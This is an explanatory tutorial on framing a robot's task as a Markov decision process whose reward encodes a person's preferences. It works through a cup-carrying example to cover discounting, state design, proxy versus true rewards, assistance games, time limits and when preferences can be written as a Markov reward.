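# Modelling a robot's task as a Markov decision process whose reward function encodes a person's preferences

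## What a Markov decision process is and where a person's preferences enter it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which a person or machine makes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It consists of the situations that can arise (states), the choices available in each (actions), the probability that each choice leads to each next situation (transitions) and a number for every step (reward). The decision-maker tries to maximize the expected total reward. Planners in business and engineering use MDPs, and so does reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

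When a robot works for a person, its reward function should reflect what that person wants. The robot's builder can write the whole function in advance and treat it as final, or accept that nobody has told the robot everything and leave part of the function unknown for the robot to estimate. A small household task is enough to show all the parts of the model and what difference the unknown part makes.

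### A robot, a cup and a laptop

A robot has to carry a cup from a counter to a table. The long route takes four steps. The short route takes two but passes over a laptop, and the cup has a 0.1 chance of spilling on the second step. The cup reaches the table even if it spills. Each step reduces the total reward by 1, because the person is waiting. A spill reduces it by a further θ, which is 50 if the person values the laptop and 5 if not.

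A **state** is what the model records about the situation at one moment. Here the state is the robot's position, which can be one of six: the counter, the laptop, three positions on the long way, and the table. An **action** is a choice open to the robot in a state. At the counter it can set off on the short way or the long way; after that it can only carry on. The **transition function**, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The **reward function** assigns a number to each step. In this task every number is negative because it is a penalty.

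| Position | Action | What happens | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Short way | Robot moves over the laptop | 1 | −1 |
| Counter | Long way | Robot moves to the first long-way position | 1 | −1 |
| Each long-way position | Carry on | Robot moves to the next position, and from the third to the table | 1 | −1 |
| Laptop | Carry on | Robot reaches the table, no spill | 0.9 | −1 |
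| Laptop | Carry on | Robot reaches the table after a spill | 0.1 | −1 − θ |

(The spill appears here as an event on a step and not as a seventh state. That works because the run ends at the table, so nothing later depends on whether the laptop is wet.)

"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the probabilities of what comes next do not depend on anything that happened earlier. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), treats this **Markov property** in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose the robot sometimes fills the cup to the brim, and full cups spill more often. Then "over the laptop" is no longer an adequate state, and the modeller has to add how full the cup is.

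### Returns, values and the Bellman equation

A **policy** is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. In the cup task, the robot has a real choice only at the counter, so a policy either picks one of the two routes or gives each a probability.

The **return** is the sum of the rewards over a run. On the long way it is always −4. On the short way it is −2 if nothing spills, and with a spill it is −52 for a person who values the laptop and −7 for one who does not. The **value** of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. For example, the value once the robot is over the laptop is −1 − 0.1θ, which is −6 for the first person and −1.5 for the second.

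The **horizon** is the number of steps whose rewards count toward the sum. The cup task ends at the table after at most four steps, so a horizon of four covers all of it. Some tasks have no natural end, and their rewards can add up to infinity, as they do if the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step before it. With γ = 0.9, the endless stream of 1s adds up to 10, and the long way with the cup would have a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44. The cup example doesn't use discounting, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

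Researchers disagree somewhat about what the discount factor γ stands for. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it as an assumption that the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Economists use it to describe how willing a person is to trade present for future benefits. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning setting, because a γ below 1 keeps sums finite and makes the standard algorithms converge. This is awkward when an MDP is used to represent preferences, because an engineer who lowers γ to help an algorithm converge also changes what the model implies about the person's patience, perhaps without meaning to.

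The remaining problem is to find the best policy. The mathematician Richard Bellman observed in 1957 that whatever the first decision is, the decisions after it must be the best ones available from wherever it leads. Writing V\*(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, this becomes the **Bellman equation**:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

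Each action's total is the reward expected on this step plus the discounted best value of the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to. The best value of the present state is the largest of these totals, and the best action is the one that achieves it. The table has a value of 0 because the run ends there. Applying the equation backwards from the table gives the long way the higher total when θ is 50 and the short way the higher total when θ is 5.

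The Bellman equation is more useful on longer problems than on a choice between two routes, which anyone could work out directly. Rawat recounts Bellman's example of a process with ten stages and ten possible settings at each. Solving it as one problem takes 10 billion evaluations, or 2.77 million hours at one per second. The Bellman equation replaces it with ten problems of one stage each.

### From mail-order catalogues to robots

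MDPs were developed in the 1950s in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations well. Ronald Howard, whose 1960 book introduced a faster method of solving them, later described the work that had prompted it, which was deciding which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck should get a catalogue. According to Howard (2002), the model had about 50 states, with a transition each season, and the transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's addressing machinery. The reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using because it weighed immediate profit against the effect on later seasons. The predicted gain was a few per cent, or several million dollars a year.

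The reward was easy to specify at Sears because the company wanted profit and its accounts measured profit. A household robot has no similar record of a person's preferences about the laptop.

Other fields use different words for the same objects. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, the robot is the "controller", its surroundings are the "plant", and the aim is to keep costs low rather than rewards high. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the cup example already follows control theory's convention. Economists speak of utility, which can correspond to either reward or return. In their step-by-step models, utility per period corresponds to reward, and the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs corresponds to return. In general decision theory, utility belongs to a whole outcome, so it corresponds to return. Murphy uses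 the word in this sense when describing maximising the expected sum of rewards as a case of maximising expected utility.

Rawat adds that reward and utility are not exactly equivalent even where the symbols match. In reinforcement learning, somebody gives the algorithm a known reward function to maximise, whereas in economics, utility describes people's preferences and the researcher has to recover it from their choices. This difference matters more to a robot's builder than any difference in vocabulary.

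### What can happen, and what the person wants

Without its reward column, the table above describes what the robot can do and what may result. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call an MDP without its rewards a **world model** (Murphy's "world model" includes the rewards). They also point out that the formalism defines the best behaviour for a given reward function, but not where the reward function comes from. The Bellman equation reflects this, since the reward r is an input on the right-hand side and any r produces values on the left.

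The cup task shows why the two parts should be kept separate. The expected penalty for spilling on the short way is 0.1 × θ. The 0.1 is the probability of a spill, which depends on the cup, gripper and desk, and an engineer could estimate it by sending the robot over a dummy laptop a few hundred times. However many trials the engineer ran, they would not reveal whether θ is 50 or 5, because θ depends on how much the person cares about the laptop. The planner uses only the product of the two numbers, so it treats a one-in-ten chance of a spill with a penalty of 50 the same as a certain spill with a penalty of 5. A wrong choice of route therefore doesn't show whether the robot has misjudged the chance of a spill or how much the person would mind one.

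Psychologists rely on a similar split when they study animals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. They cite experiments in which the researcher stops an outcome from being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot was apparently pursuing a goal, while one that keeps going there was following a habit. A robot with a separate world model and reward function can pass the same sort of test. If θ changes from 50 to 5 and everything else stays the same, a planner will switch routes without relearning anything about cups.

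Abel and Ho also ask what a reward of "7" means, and answer that it has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. The same is true of θ = 50. If we multiply every number in the cup task by ten, so that the penalty is 10 for a step and 500 for a spill, the same route is still best. The original 50 means that a spill is as bad to this person as fifty more steps of waiting, which can be true or false of them.

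### A training signal or a statement about a person

There are two ways to understand the reward function, and the difference between them matters when someone asks whether the reward is right. It does not affect a planner with a fixed reward, because the equation and the best policy are the same either way.

On one view, the reward is a training signal, a number that the learning program receives after each step and tries to increase. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the learner, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the learner's task. If the reward defines the task, it may be slow to arrive or hard to maximise, but it cannot be wrong, because there is no separate standard it could fail to match.

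The other understanding is that the reward is a statement of what a person wants. Sutton and Barto also hold this view, calling the reward signal the designer's way of communicating to the agent "what you want achieved". One of their exercises depends on the difference between the two understandings. A designer gives a robot in a maze +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it does not get any better at escaping. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so a robot that eventually blunders its way out is already doing as well as the reward allows. The reward is well defined as a training signal, but it is wrong as a statement that the designer wants the robot out quickly.

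The **true reward** expresses what the person wants, and the **proxy reward** is the one the robot has been given. When the two differ, it is usually because the designer forgot something, but the difference can be deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work from 2010 by Singh and others, who found that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer may do best to give it a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success.

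When the true reward can differ from the proxy, a robot can be uncertain about the true reward, and that uncertainty can change how it acts. Suppose the designer tests the robot on an empty desk and writes down a reward of −1 per step, with no mention of spills. A robot that takes this as the definition of its task will behave as if θ were 0 and carry the cup over any laptop in its way. But the designer had no reason to mention spills, because every value of θ leads to the same behaviour on an empty desk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. On this reading, the −1 per step does not narrow down θ. The robot can then hold a **belief** about θ, which is a probability for each possible value, and revise it as it learns more about the person.

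Economists have worked with unknown rewards for decades. Rawat gives the example of a maintenance manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine, a simplified version of a problem that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. A reinforcement learning researcher takes the running profits and the replacement cost as given and computes when to replace the engine, which in Rawat's version is at high mileage. An economist observes when the manager replaces engines and infers the costs that would explain those decisions.

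This second approach assumes the person has a true reward function to recover. If the person has no settled view about the laptop, or has preferences that no reward function can represent, then no true reward exists, and a belief about θ doesn't describe anything real.

A robot that has learned θ should use it to serve the person rather than adopt the person's reward function as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. If the robot simply adopted the reward function it had inferred, it would try to get coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, which the robot gets better at as it learns the human's reward function. The paper models this as a two-player game,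 now known as an assistance game, in which the robot's payoff is the human's reward but only the human knows θ.

So when a robot lowers its estimate of θ from 50 to 5, it is correcting a belief about one person, and its aim does not change. If it then goes to work for somebody else, it keeps that aim but has to estimate θ again, because it doesn't know how much the new owner minds a wet laptop.

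## Choosing the states, actions, transitions and time horizon

A builder has to decide which situations, choices and time steps the model contains before specifying what a person wants from the robot. Several of these decisions affect which preferences the model can represent. The effect is easy to measure in the cup task, because the task can be summarised by one number, the value of θ at which the robot should switch routes.

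We can find it by working backwards from the table. The three positions on the long way have values of −1, −2 and −3, so taking the long way is worth −4. The position over the laptop has a value of −1 − 0.1θ, so taking the short way is worth −2 − 0.1θ.

| θ | Short way | Long way | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.5 | −4 | Short |
| 20 | −4 | −4 | Either |
| 50 | −7 | −4 | Long |

The break-even point is θ = 20, where a 0.1 chance of a spill is as bad as two extra steps of waiting. A careless choice of action set or time limit can move this point or otherwise change the best route, even though the person's feelings about the laptop haven't changed.

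### What the state has to include

The state must include every fact that affects how much the person minds what happens, as well as the facts that the Markov property requires. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the state breaks the Markov property because it includes the robot's current camera image but not its velocity, so the same action after two identical images can lead to different places. Adding recent images or an estimate of the velocity may fix this.

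A builder can test for the problem by checking whether the past helps predict the next observation once the present is known. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns this check into a score between 0 and 1. A statistical model first predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. The score is the fraction by which using the two previous steps then reduces the remaining error.

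Mysore tried it on CartPole, a standard simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the program could see positions and velocities, the score was 0 and it earned the full reward of 500. With the velocities hidden, the score rose to 0.42 and the reward fell to 43. Giving the program two earlier observations as well brought the reward back to 500.

The score did worse in a larger trial. Mysore added sensor noise to 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm and made the noise depend more and more on its own past, which should have raised the score every time. The score rose in seven combinations and fell in eight, mainly because the first statistical model had learned the noise along with the task. Even on CartPole with hidden velocities, the score was only 0.002 when the cart moved at random. A high score is therefore a good reason to look for information missing from the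 state, but a low score is weak evidence that the state is complete.

A test of this kind can't detect that the state omits a fact about preferences, because a fact can matter to a person without changing what happens next. Suppose the robot makes two trips, and the person assigns a penalty of 5 to a first spill and 50 to a second. A past spill doesn't affect how the robot moves or how likely the next cup is to spill, so a state containing only the robot's position passes the test. But on the second trip, the robot should take the short route if it didn't spill on the first trip and the long route if it did. A policy that depends only on position and trip number can't base the choice of route on whether there was an earlier spill.

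Adding a "has spilled" bit to the state fixes this, though it doubles the six states of each trip to twelve. The Bellman equation then gives the first spill its full penalty of 6.5. The spill itself incurs 5, and it forces the robot to take the long way next time, which raises the penalty for that trip from 2.5 to 4.

Each further bit doubles the number of states, so n bits multiply it by 2ⁿ. Ten bits turn six states into 6,144, and twenty turn them into more than six million. Rawat notes that the full history can always serve as the state, but that would make the number of states grow as fast as possible. A more practical approach is to ask, for each fact, whether the person would ever want the robot to act differently because of it. The colour of the cup probably doesn't matter in this way, but whether the laptop is already wet does. Even with a well-chosen state, there may be some preferences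 that no reward function over it can express.

### Motor commands or whole skills

An action can be as small as a command to one motor or as large as "bring the cup". Smaller actions allow more behaviours but give the robot more to learn. In *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a walking robot for research, one learning algorithm chose from eight ready-made movements. The robot still got stuck at times while learning on the real hardware.

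When actions are large, the model may leave out the one the person would have liked best. The cup robot, for example, has no action for crossing the laptop slowly. Suppose a slow crossing would take three steps in total and cut the chance of a spill to 0.01. It would be worth −3 − 0.01θ. When θ is 50, that is −3.5, which is better than the long way's −4. With this action available, the long way is best only if θ is above 100.

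Someone who watches the original robot take the long way round may reasonably wonder why it doesn't slow down instead. Nothing in the model would reveal that this action is missing, because the robot chose the best action it had. The builder is more likely to learn of the omission from the person's complaints than from the planner's output.

### The person as part of the surroundings

The transition function covers everything that happens in response to the robot, which can include the person's actions. Suppose the person sees the robot coming and snatches the laptop away three times out of four, and a spill on the bare desk carries no penalty. The chance of a wet laptop then falls from 0.1 to 0.025. For the person who values the laptop, the short way is now the best route, with a value of −3.25.

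This plan is bad because it works by making the person jump up, and the reward function doesn't penalize that. If the builder includes a person's actions in the transition function, the reward has to include a penalty for the person's effort.

The builder also measured the figure of three in four under one robot behaviour, and it may change under another. A person who finds that the robot always crosses the laptop may move the laptop for good, or give up and stop watching. Rawat describes a similar simplification in recommender systems, which often treat a user's clicks as a response from the environment even though users are exploring and choosing for themselves. Rawat calls this a modelling choice, not a fact about the world. The choice is reasonable as long as the person's behaviour doesn't depend much on the robot's policy. Otherwise the model needs to include the person as a second decision-maker,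 as in an assistance game.

### Two robots that worked with people

Published models differ in these choices. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) models a robot that drills screws after a worker has placed them. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that sorts objects alongside a person, in settings such as factories and households.

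| | Nikolaidis and colleagues | Vats and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot knows | The state of the workbench | The object in front of it and the skills it has learned |
| What is hidden | Whether the worker is a "safe" or an "efficient" type | Where the person wants the object and, for some objects, how to grip it |
| Actions | Drill a screw, or wait | Use a skill, ask for a lesson, ask for a preference, or hand the object over |
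| The person's part | Placing screws, as part of the transition and observation probabilities | Answering, teaching or doing the task, each at a cost |
| Reward | One function per type, learned from demonstrations | Penalties for failures and misplaced objects, minus the cost of everyone's effort |

In the 2014 study, 18 people swapped roles with the robot and each gave three demonstrations of how they wanted it to drill. A clustering algorithm found two types: "safe" workers, who wanted every screw in place before any drilling, and "efficient" workers, who wanted each screw drilled straight away. The algorithm's sorting agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The order in which people placed the screws did not affect their type, so one hidden bit was enough to describe how these workers differed.

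Nikolaidis and colleagues could treat the worker's moves as part of the environment because people mostly placed the screws as they had in their demonstrations. They also simulated workers who strayed from their usual order. The robot's reward held steady, while the reward fell for an earlier method that learned a model from the individual worker's demonstrations. The model can't represent a worker who fits neither type, such as one who wants drilling to begin after the second screw.

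The 2025 model is a **hidden-parameter MDP**, an MDP with a fixed quantity that the robot doesn't know. A hidden worker type that never changes works just like such a parameter. In the cup task, θ has two possible values, so adding it to the state turns the six states into twelve. These form six pairs, and the robot cannot tell the two states in a pair apart.

Vats and colleagues assigned numerical penalties to the person's effort. In their simulations, the penalty was 10 for the robot to handle an object, 20 for it to ask for a preference and 80 for the person to do the job. The penalty for teaching a skill was 50, 100 or 200, depending on the simulated teacher. Failing at a skill and putting an object in the wrong place each had a penalty of 100.

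These numbers determine when a lesson is worthwhile. With teaching at 100, learning a new kind of object and sorting one example costs 20 + 100 + 10 = 130, so the robot should hand a one-off object to the person, which costs 80. If two of the same kind are coming, learning the kind and sorting both costs 140, while handing both over costs 160. The planner had the robot learn the objects that came up repeatedly and hand over the rest.

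The researchers also tested the new planner on a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run. Over four runs its total cost averaged 870, against 1,075 for a planner that asked about preferences whenever it was less than 80% confident. The new planner asked 1.5 questions about preferences per run, and the other asked 14. In a fifth run the robot failed to learn how to pick up a shiny white mug, and it left all the mugs to the person. The researchers set the costs themselves and a pretrained program gave the demonstrations, so the experiment tested how well the planner minimises an assumed burden, not how burdened people felt.

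Vats and colleagues acknowledge that their planner has to know the whole list of tasks beforehand. Without that list, it can't work out whether the later benefits of a lesson will justify giving it. In any MDP, how far ahead a robot should look depends on how long a step is, when a run ends and how much weight later rewards get.

### The length of a step

The time between decisions in the model can be longer than the time between the robot's commands. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) describes a robot arm that received a command every 8 milliseconds, while the learning program chose a new action every 40 milliseconds in the baseline version. The paper reports finding little guidance in the literature on how to choose this interval. Shorter steps allow finer control, but longer ones can make the task easier to learn, unless they are so long that the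 robot collects data too slowly.

Very short time steps make learning hard because each action has little effect. According to *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026), if an action lasts for a single step, the difference in value between a good action and a bad one shrinks in proportion to the length of the step. The learner then has to tell apart values that are almost equal.

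*Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach* (2019) shows that time steps can be too short or too long, though in a fluid simulation rather than on a robot. The program had to control swirls that form at a regular rate. When it changed its action every 0.5% of a swirl's period, each random action it tried was too brief to have a visible effect, and it learned nothing. When it acted once per period, it was too slow to control the swirls. Changing the action about every 10% of a period worked well. If a robot isn't learning, it is therefore worth trying both longer and shorter steps, since the failure alone doesn't show which is needed.

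The time step can also be too long for any good policy to exist. *About Time* (2025) constructs a task in which a policy that waits a tenth of a time unit before moving earns a reward of about 11, while no policy that can act only at the ticks of a coarser clock earns more than zero. Instead of fixing the step, a designer can let the robot choose how long each action lasts. *Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) tests this in simulation and on real robots, and reports faster learning and lower energy use than with fixed steps.

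The rewards have to match the length of the time step. Suppose a builder halves the step in the cup task, so that the routes take eight and four steps, but leaves the penalty at 1 per step. Travel time is now penalized twice as heavily, and the break-even value of θ rises from 20 to 40. For a person with θ = 30, the robot now crosses the laptop, even though the builder only wanted smoother movement.

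### When a run ends

A run can end because the task is over or because someone stopped it early. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, calls the first **termination** and the second **truncation**, and gives the example of a racing car. If the race ends after the last lap, the car can cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If the experimenters just stopped recording after that lap, the car should drive as though the race were continuing.

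Confusing a training cutoff with a real ending changes what the robot learns. If the builder stops every training run of the cup task after three steps and treats the stop as a real ending, the long way's total reward appears to be −3 instead of −4, because the run stops just short of the table. The break-even value of θ then falls to 10. With θ = 15, the robot would learn to take the long way, although the short way is better (−3.5 against −4). The builder can correct this by adding the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. Here that value is −1, for the one remaining step, which brings the long way's total back to −4.

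In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated one-legged hopper. After training on runs of only 200 steps, the hopper could keep going for at least a million. They also argue that when a time limit is really part of the task, the time left belongs in the state. In one example, a jump gives a reward of +1 but lands the program in a trap that gives −1 at every later step. The best policy is to stay put until the last moment and then jump, which the program can't do unless the time left is one of its inputs. With that input, the hopper learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance.

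That dive is correct if only the distance after a fixed time matters, but it is a mistake if the designer wanted a robot that can hop, because the time limit then misrepresents the task. If the cup robot's person leaves the room after three steps, the limit is a real part of the task, so the state needs a clock and the reward should include a penalty for a cup that arrives too late.

### What a discount factor implies about the person

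With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the long way is worth about −3.44. The spill can happen only on the second step, so its expected penalty is multiplied by 0.9 once, and the short way is worth −1.9 − 0.09θ. The two are equal at θ = 17.1. For a person with θ = 18, discounting therefore changes the best route from the short way to the long way.

| θ = 18 | Short way | Long way | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
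| γ = 1 | −3.8 | −4 | Short |
| γ = 0.9 | −3.52 | −3.44 | Long |

A low γ makes the robot choose the slower route here, which may be surprising because people often think of a low γ as impatience. Discounting shrinks the penalties for the third and fourth steps of the slower route more than it shrinks the penalty for a spill on the second step. In general the break-even is 10(γ + γ²), which is only 7.5 when γ is 0.5.

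The discount factor γ and the horizon are claims about the person as well as computational settings. Builders still often lower γ. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), programs based on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the real objective has no discounting.

One solution is to keep two discount factors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses separate symbols for the true discount factor and the one in the learning program. A builder could train the cup robot with γ = 0.9 and then compare the finished policies with γ = 1. At θ = 18, this comparison would show that the robot had learned the wrong route.

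The discount factor γ also has to change with the length of a step, or shortening the step will make the robot look less far ahead in real time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) keeps the effective horizon fixed by setting 1/(1 − γ) equal to the desired time span divided by the step length. With γ = 0.9, the span is ten steps. If the builder halves the step length, the same span is twenty steps, so γ should be 0.95.

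A person's preferences may not fit any single γ. Constant discounting implies that someone who prefers the later of two rewards when both are far off will still prefer it when both are near. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that people and animals often reverse such preferences, which fits a discount curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. If a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value, a person prefers 10 now to 15 one step later, but prefers 15 in eleven steps to 10 in ten. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody had established fixed discounting as a general model of human preferences. Pitis uses seven axioms of rational choice to derive a discount that can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1 for a while.

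A wrong γ also matters when the robot infers someone's preferences from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under the standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. Their theorem is about the worst case when the reward could be almost any function, and they say that restricting the set of possible rewards may help.

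It helps a great deal in the cup task, where θ is the only unknown. If a person who doesn't discount takes the short way, their θ is at most 20. A robot that wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that θ is at most 17.1, which is wrong only for people whose θ is between 17.1 and 20.

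## Checking that the preferences can be written as a reward function

Estimating θ makes sense only if the person's preferences fit a reward function of the assumed form. They may not fit even when the person knows exactly what they want, so a builder should check this before writing a reward or having the robot learn one. One check starts from how the person ranks outcomes, and another from which behaviours they would accept.

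### Five conditions on a person's preferences

The **reward hypothesis**, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when it holds. They start with a person who ranks histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries that lead to different histories with known probabilities. They proved that a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce this ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

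**Completeness** means that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, as they might be between a scratched table and a ten-minute wait. **Transitivity** means that someone who prefers waiting to a scratched table, and a scratched table to a wet laptop, must also prefer waiting to a wet laptop. **Independence** means that mixing the same alternative into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and nothing to a coin toss between coffee and nothing. People who weigh risks unevenly can violate independence.

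**Continuity** requires that, when a person ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one. The person with θ = 50 prefers a quick delivery without a spill (−2) to the long way (−4), and the long way to a quick delivery with a spill (−52). They are indifferent between the long way and a quick delivery with a 0.04 chance of a spill, because 0.96 × (−2) + 0.04 × (−52) = −4. Someone who would not accept any chance of a spill, however small, to save two steps has no such break-even point, so no finite θ describes their preferences.

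The fifth axiom, **temporal γ-indifference**, is about what happens when an extra step comes first. Write t·A for the step t followed by the lottery A, and u for the person's utility. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

The paper states the axiom as indifference between two lotteries so that it doesn't presuppose u. The extra step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it must shrink every difference by the same factor and can't reverse any. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot brings soup or water, and one of the two must be delayed by a minute. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires that the person not care which one is delayed, but somebody who wants hot soup will care. The builder can fix this by including the soup's temperature in the observations,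 because lukewarm soup after a delay and hot soup after a delay are then different outcomes.

The reward now follows in one line. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own, and take A to be any history h and B the empty one:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This has the same form as the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

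The theorem also covers a person who sees things that the robot doesn't, such as a spill behind it. In that case, both the axioms and the reward apply to the person's observations.

### When one discount factor is not enough

In this formula γ(t) can differ from step to step, whereas a standard MDP has the same γ throughout. Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure that builds the reward from a person's comparisons. It calculates γ(t) by comparing a step with the same step taken twice, using γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If two minutes of waiting are 1.9 times as bad as one, γ(t) is 0.9. If the person gets more irritated as time passes and two minutes are 2.5 times as bad as one, γ(t) is 1.5, which violates the fifth axiom.

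*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) replaces temporal γ-indifference with memorylessness, the assumption that a shared past never changes which of two futures the person prefers. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier on all later rewards, and the multiplier can exceed 1. A plain sum of rewards, as in the cup task, needs a stronger axiom that fixes every multiplier at 1.

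Some irritable people have preferences that no multiplier fits. A multiplier of 1.5 on a minute's wait applies to all later events, so it only fits someone who, after waiting a minute, also minds a spill 1.5 times as much.

Pitis derives a similar formula from the seven axioms mentioned earlier, and gives an example of preferences that no single γ can represent. Someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. With γ = 0.9 and a state that records only which path the person is on, Pitis finds the rewards that give the right values for the low path and for four routes that involve jumping down. Those rewards make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which puts the two in the wrong order. Their order is also wrong for every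 other γ below 1.

### Tasks defined by acceptable behaviour

A person may find it easier to describe how the robot should behave than to rank lotteries. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define one type of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. They also define tasks by rankings of policies or of whole runs, and prove that all three types include tasks that no Markov reward can express.

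One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A policy that goes left in every square but one is nearly identical to an acceptable policy, yet it has to rank below all four. No reward function that depends only on the robot's position and action can produce this ranking.

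Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. In a household version, a robot puts tea or coffee on each of two tables for a person who wants one of each and doesn't mind which goes where. Let a and b be the rewards for tea and coffee at the first table, and c and d the corresponding rewards at the second.

| First table | Second table | Acceptable? | Total reward |
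|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | a + d |
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | b + c |
| Tea | Tea | No | a + c |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of M each. Then the unacceptable totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, the maximum, so both equal M. Serving two teas is therefore as good as serving one of each. The argument also holds with discounting, which only multiplies c and d by γ.

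Abel and colleagues point out that no reward function can express this task, whatever the transitions or the discount factor. If both acceptable policies are optimal, tea and coffee are both best choices at each table regardless of what the robot does at the other, so every combination is optimal.

These preferences break temporal γ-indifference, one of the five axioms. Under this axiom, an earlier step can shrink a preference but not reverse it. Here, the person prefers coffee at the second table after tea at the first, but prefers tea after coffee. The preferences of the person in the previous section who minds a second spill far more than a first also break the axiom, because a past spill reverses which route they prefer on the next trip.

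Abel and colleagues also describe a task that can't be written as a reward function because it distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. An example is a rule about the cellar for a robot that never goes there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and a builder can safely ignore them, since the two policies lead to identical histories.

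### A test for whether a reward exists

For a small task, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward function exists. Abel and colleagues first calculate how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The acceptable policies must have equal values that are higher than those of the other policies by some margin, and these requirements can be written as linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming then finds the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is above zero, those rewards encode the preferences. Otherwise, no suitable reward function exists.

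There may be far too many unacceptable policies to compare, but it is enough to check those that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Improving any unacceptable policy one state at a time can make it optimal, and this process must pass through one of these neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set. So if the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours, they also beat all the other unacceptable policies. Checking only the neighbours keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the problem.

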